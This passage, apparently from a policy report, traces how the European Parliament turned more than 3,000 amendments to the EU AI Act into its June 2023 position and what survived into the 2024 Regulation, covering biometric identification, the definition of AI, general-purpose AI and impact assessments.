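Eight of the changes fared as follows in Parliament's position of June 2023 and in Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the Act as adopted in 2024:

| Change in the draft | Parliament, June 2023 | Act as adopted in 2024 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on predictive policing | Wider, including predictions based on location | Only predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits (Article 5) | Narrowed |
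| Influencing voters and counting votes are high-risk | Influencing voters only | Influencing voters only (Annex III) | Partly kept |
| Health and life insurance and emergency patient triage are high-risk | Both | Both (Annex III) | Kept |
| Deepfakes and AI-written articles are high-risk | Disclosure duties instead | Disclosure duties instead (Article 50) | Narrowed |
| Public authorities register high-risk systems | Also the largest online platforms | Public authorities, but entries on policing and migration are not public (Article 49) | Kept, with exceptions |
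| Error-free data as an aim | Providers check data for errors | Close to the draft's wording (Article 10) | Kept |
| Right to complain, with deadlines and access to court | Kept, with a right to explanation | Complaint and explanation, but no deadlines or separate court remedy (Articles 85 and 86) | Narrowed |
| Commission takes over cross-border cases | An AI Office coordinates national authorities | Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose AI models instead (Article 88) | Dropped |

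The entry on children's development also disappeared. Its wording was so broad that it could have covered a large share of educational software and many games.

Some of the draft's general language lasted longer. Amendment 6 stated that AI should be "a human-centric technology" and should not replace human autonomy. The European Parliament adopted that paragraph almost unchanged in June 2023, except that AI was now to serve the needs of "society" instead of "the people".

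## Turning more than 3,000 amendments into one position

Members of IMCO and LIBE had tabled about 3,000 amendments to the AI Act by the deadline of 1 June 2022. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, MEPs insist on importance of impact assessments* gives "some 3,000", while Table.Media counted more than 3,300. The two figures are probably compatible, because Parliament numbers the amendments to a bill in one series, and Benifei and Tudorache's draft had used the first 309 numbers. If Table.Media took the last number in the series as its total, subtracting 309 leaves roughly 3,000.

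The European Parliament's *Draft Voting List on the Draft Report* (2023), a 351-page schedule for the committee vote, numbers the amendments up to 3242 by the end of the high-risk list. Members tabled at least 2,933 of these, not counting any amendments to later annexes. The other five committees contributed more than 400 through their opinions.

The total makes the disagreement look bigger than it was. Ten of the amendments make the same change, deleting the exception that would let police use live facial recognition to look for crime victims and missing children. Their signatories range from The Left to Jorge Buxadé Villalba of Spain's far-right Vox party, and Tudorache signed two of the ten.

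### The co-rapporteurs' own amendments

Both men also tabled amendments outside the joint draft. Parltrack, a database of MEPs' work, lists 361 for Tudorache on its page *Activities of Dragoş TUDORACHE related to 2021/0106(COD)*. He signed many with Svenja Hahn and others with a mostly Romanian group of colleagues. Benifei signed his with other Social Democrats.

When the two differed, Benifei tended to delete exceptions that Tudorache would have kept in a narrower form. The Commission had exempted foreign authorities that use AI under police and judicial cooperation agreements with the EU. Benifei moved to delete this exemption, while Tudorache would have limited it to trusted countries that share the EU's values. The Commission's ban on social scoring applied only if the score led to certain kinds of unfair treatment. Benifei wanted to remove those conditions, while Tudorache wanted to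 reword one and add another. They agreed on police use of live facial recognition, where both moved to delete every exception.

Tudorache had some interests of his own. CEPA, a think tank that republished Euractiv's coverage of the amendments, noted that liberals wanted a new article to bring the metaverse (shared virtual worlds) under the law. This was probably Amendment 902, which Tudorache and nine colleagues proposed, but no such article survived.

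### What the groups and the other committees wanted

The political groups disagreed most predictably about the high-risk list. According to CEPA, conservatives wanted to take credit scoring off it and let companies judge whether their systems posed a significant risk. The Greens wanted to add software that recommends media content, handles payments or collects debts, and asked for strict environmental requirements. Liberals and conservatives wanted lower maximum fines, while the centre-left wanted higher ones.

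Left and right agreed more on enforcement. Both were willing to give a central EU authority more power to investigate, but they disagreed on which one. The Greens wanted the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for EU institutions, to supervise large companies, while the conservatives preferred a more independent AI Board.

The EPP's three leading MEPs on the bill, Voss, Clune and Maydell, tabled many amendments together. Voss also wrote the JURI opinion and Maydell the ITRE opinion, so the EPP could propose the same text both there and in the lead committees. Several of JURI's amendments match word for word ones that the three tabled in the lead committees. The European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2022), which JURI adopted in September, proposed general principles for all AI systems, and Parliament later included a set of these in its position.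 ITRE wanted an internationally agreed definition of AI and more help for small firms.

Where JURI and ITRE had exclusive competence, the voting list marks their amendments "Adopted without vote". For ITRE, this covered accuracy and cybersecurity. Human oversight was one of JURI's subjects. Benifei and his colleagues had tabled an amendment linked to it, but even though he was co-rapporteur, the amendment never came to a vote because JURI's text replaced it.

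The transport committee, which had no such privilege, adopted its opinion in July 2022 by 37 votes to 1, with 4 abstentions. Among other things, it wanted safety software for roads and utilities to count as high-risk only if a failure would directly cause significant harm.

### How they organised the talks

Because two committees led on the bill, most groups had two negotiators. Clune was the EPP's shadow rapporteur in IMCO and Voss in LIBE. For the Greens/EFA, Kim van Sparrentak followed the bill in IMCO and Sergey Lagodinsky in LIBE. S&D already had Benifei in IMCO, so it added Petar Vitanov, from Bulgaria, in LIBE. Renew had Tudorache in LIBE and added Hahn in IMCO. Kosma Złotowski negotiated for ECR and Kateřina Konečná for The Left. Jean-Lin Lacapelle and his French colleagues tabled most of ID's amendments.

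Benifei and Tudorache circulated draft compromises in batches, beginning with the easier parts. Staff settled what wording they could in technical meetings and passed the rest to political meetings of the MEPs.

The numbering of the compromise amendments fits this order. Compromise 1 covers the bodies that check high-risk systems before sale, compromise 2 covers technical standards and registration, and compromise 6 covers the scope of the law. The high-risk list, the bans and the definition of AI are in compromises 10, 11 and 12.

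This was a sensible way to build trust, and it gave the groups a growing body of agreed text that they would lose if the talks failed. But it also pushed most of the hard decisions into the last few months, when the groups could trade one for another in private. The European Parliament's (2023) final report lists five committee discussions of the bill, the last on 26 October 2022. The committees voted more than six months later, and in that time the negotiators settled nearly everything that people outside Parliament were arguing about.

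### A worked example: Article 5

The bans in Article 5 show how a few compromises could replace hundreds of amendments. The voting list splits the article between Compromise 11, which covers most of the bans, including those on manipulation and social scoring, and Compromise 11A, which covers only remote biometric identification.

The committees would vote on each compromise first. If it passed, all the amendments to the same provisions would "fall" without a vote. Adopting compromise 11 would make more than 200 amendments fall, and adopting 11A another 99. One of those 99 was Amendment 1286, from Hahn and eleven colleagues. It was listed as compatible with compromise 11, so members could have added it to that text, but only if they first rejected 11A.

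If 11A had failed, the committees would have had to go through the individual amendments in a fixed order. The first came from three Swedish members of the EPP, Jörgen Warborn, Arba Kokalari and Tomas Tobé, who wanted to delete the ban on live biometric identification by police. The Left's version was next, followed by others from liberals, Greens and Social Democrats. Adopting any of them could have caused later ones to lapse.

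The split also let members oppose the text on biometric identification without opposing the other bans. The EPP needed this option because it supported most of the deal but not a complete ban on facial recognition by police.

### Biometric identification

The Commission's proposal had three exceptions to the ban on live identification by police: searching for victims, preventing a terrorist attack or another threat to life, and finding people suspected of serious crimes. By the summer of 2022, S&D, Renew and the Greens all wanted to remove these exceptions. Agence Europe reported "broad consensus" for a ban when the committees debated the amendments on 30 June.

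In their own amendments, the co-rapporteurs supported a full ban. Tudorache also proposed deleting the recitals that explained the exceptions and how police would get permission to use them.

The committees adopted a text close to what the two men wanted. It banned live identification in public places for everyone, including private companies. Police could still search recorded footage, but only with a court's permission and when investigating a serious crime that had already happened.

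The EPP never accepted this part of the deal. When the bill reached plenary in June 2023, the group tried to restore exceptions for missing people and terrorist attacks. The other groups saw this as a breach of their agreement, and the plenary rejected the amendments.

### The definition of AI

The dispute over the definition was about how much ordinary software the law would cover. The Commission had combined a general definition with a list of techniques in Annex I. The list, which the Commission could update later, included statistical methods that many companies didn't consider AI. Voss wanted to leave out certain static algorithms. Vitanov, like Tudorache, argued for a broad definition covering "the widest possible area".

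Members proposed 19 new versions of the main definition. The joint draft's version and two from other committees brought the total to 22. Benifei and his colleagues wanted to delete the Commission's power to update the list of techniques, while Tudorache and Hahn wanted to keep it in a changed form.

The negotiators settled the definition of AI in March 2023 by starting from the one used by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. The EPP had asked for this, partly because it would make agreement with the United States easier. The text describes a machine-based system with some degree of autonomy that produces outputs such as predictions or decisions. It drops the list of techniques, as the left had wanted. This was probably the cleanest of the four compromises, since each side got what it cared about most.

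### General-purpose AI and the call for a summit

The joint draft had left out general-purpose AI, but MEPs had already raised the subject before ChatGPT appeared. In June 2022, five months earlier, The Left and Vitanov's group of Social Democrats had tabled identical definitions of AI systems with "indeterminate uses".

General-purpose AI systems did not fit well into a law that sorted AI by its use. A company that builds a general model may not know whether a customer will use it to write poems or rank job applicants, and the customer may know too little about the model to meet the high-risk requirements. After ChatGPT's release, the co-rapporteurs had to decide how much responsibility to put on the model's developer, and they circulated a proposal in March 2023.

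On 17 April Benifei, Tudorache and ten other MEPs working on the bill published an open letter calling on US President Joe Biden and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen to convene a global summit and agree on principles for developing and controlling very powerful AI. They were responding partly to a letter from the Future of Life Institute, which had asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The MEPs shared some of the institute's concerns but thought parts of its letter alarmist. Britain hosted the first global summit on AI safety that November.

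Parliament's final text put duties on developers of "foundation models", large models that others can adapt to many tasks. These developers would have to assess and reduce foreseeable risks, document the model and register it in an EU database. Developers of generative AI would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used for training. The duties applied whatever the customer did with the model, a departure from the Commission's approach. The negotiators wrote these rules in a few weeks, leaving much less time for scrutiny than the rest of the bill had received.

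### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Benifei cared particularly about the fundamental rights impact assessment, which he called "a crucial point that is missing in the Commission's proposal" in the June 2022 debate. S&D and several other groups wanted anyone planning to use a high-risk system to carry one out first.

The argument for the assessment was that the developer's checks are not enough, because the same software can be harmless in one place and harmful in another. For example, a system for spotting benefit fraud might work well on average but wrongly flag many people in a poor district. The main argument against the assessment was its cost, especially for small organisations that buy such systems and have no one to carry it out.

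Parliament adopted a broad version that would require nearly all users of high-risk systems to describe who might be affected and how they would limit any harm. If they could find no way to limit it, they could not use the system. Systems that manage critical infrastructure were exempt, and small companies had lighter duties to notify and consult others.

### The votes of May and June 2023

The committees moved their vote from 9 November 2022 to 26 April 2023 and then to 11 May. The groups reached their political deal on 27 April, one day after the second date.

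The committees adopted the report on 11 May by 83 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions. Agence Europe's *MEPs ready to negotiate on artificial intelligence framework with EU Council* gives 84 votes in favour, but the roll call in the final report and the European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2023) both name 83 people. They voted as follows:

| Group | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
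| EPP | 26 | 2 | 1 |
| S&D | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Renew | 14 | 0 | 3 |
| Greens/EFA | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| ECR | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| ID | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| The Left | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| No group | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Benifei kept his whole group together, and Tudorache nearly did. The three liberals who abstained, Andrus Ansip, Dita Charanzová and Morten Løkkegaard, had not signed their group's amendments to delete the police exceptions, although that may not be why they abstained. Kokalari and Tobé cast the EPP's two votes against. No one from The Left voted in favour, though its MEPs had taken part in the talks and backed many of the same bans.

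The roll-call sheet covers only the final vote, so it doesn't show who opposed compromise 11A. The overall majority therefore makes the groups look more united on biometric identification than they were.

The report's first recital illustrates the bargain. The Commission had written that the law's purpose was to improve the internal market. Parliament put trustworthy AI and the protection of health, safety, rights, democracy and the environment first, followed by innovation and the market. Other new recitals protected the right to strike and exempted AI built solely for scientific research.

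On 14 June the plenary approved the position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to Citeline's *EU AI Act Proposal Adopted By Parliament In Landslide Plenary Vote*. The plenary then agreed to Tudorache's request to send the bill back to the committees for negotiations with the governments.

### The deal with the governments

The trilogues began the same evening and ended on 8 December 2023, after a final round of more than 37 hours. The two committees approved the deal on 13 February 2024 by 71 votes to 8, with 7 abstentions, as Agence Europe's *MEPs approve Interinstitutional Agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act* reported. The plenary approved it on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions.

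Parliament lost most on biometric identification. The final law lets police identify people live in the three kinds of situation the Commission had listed, though with tighter limits and normally only with prior approval from a judge or independent authority. Searching recorded footage became high-risk instead of banned. The definition of AI survived almost intact because the governments also accepted the OECD's approach. France, Germany and Italy had resisted binding rules on general-purpose AI in the final weeks, but Parliament kept them in a different form. All developers have basic duties on documentation and copyright, with some relief for open-source models, and developers of the most powerful models must also test for and reduce systemic risks. The impact assessment became much narrower. It applies mainly to public bodies and private companies providing public services, and to anyone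 using AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance, so most private employers that use AI to choose between job applicants don't have to do one.
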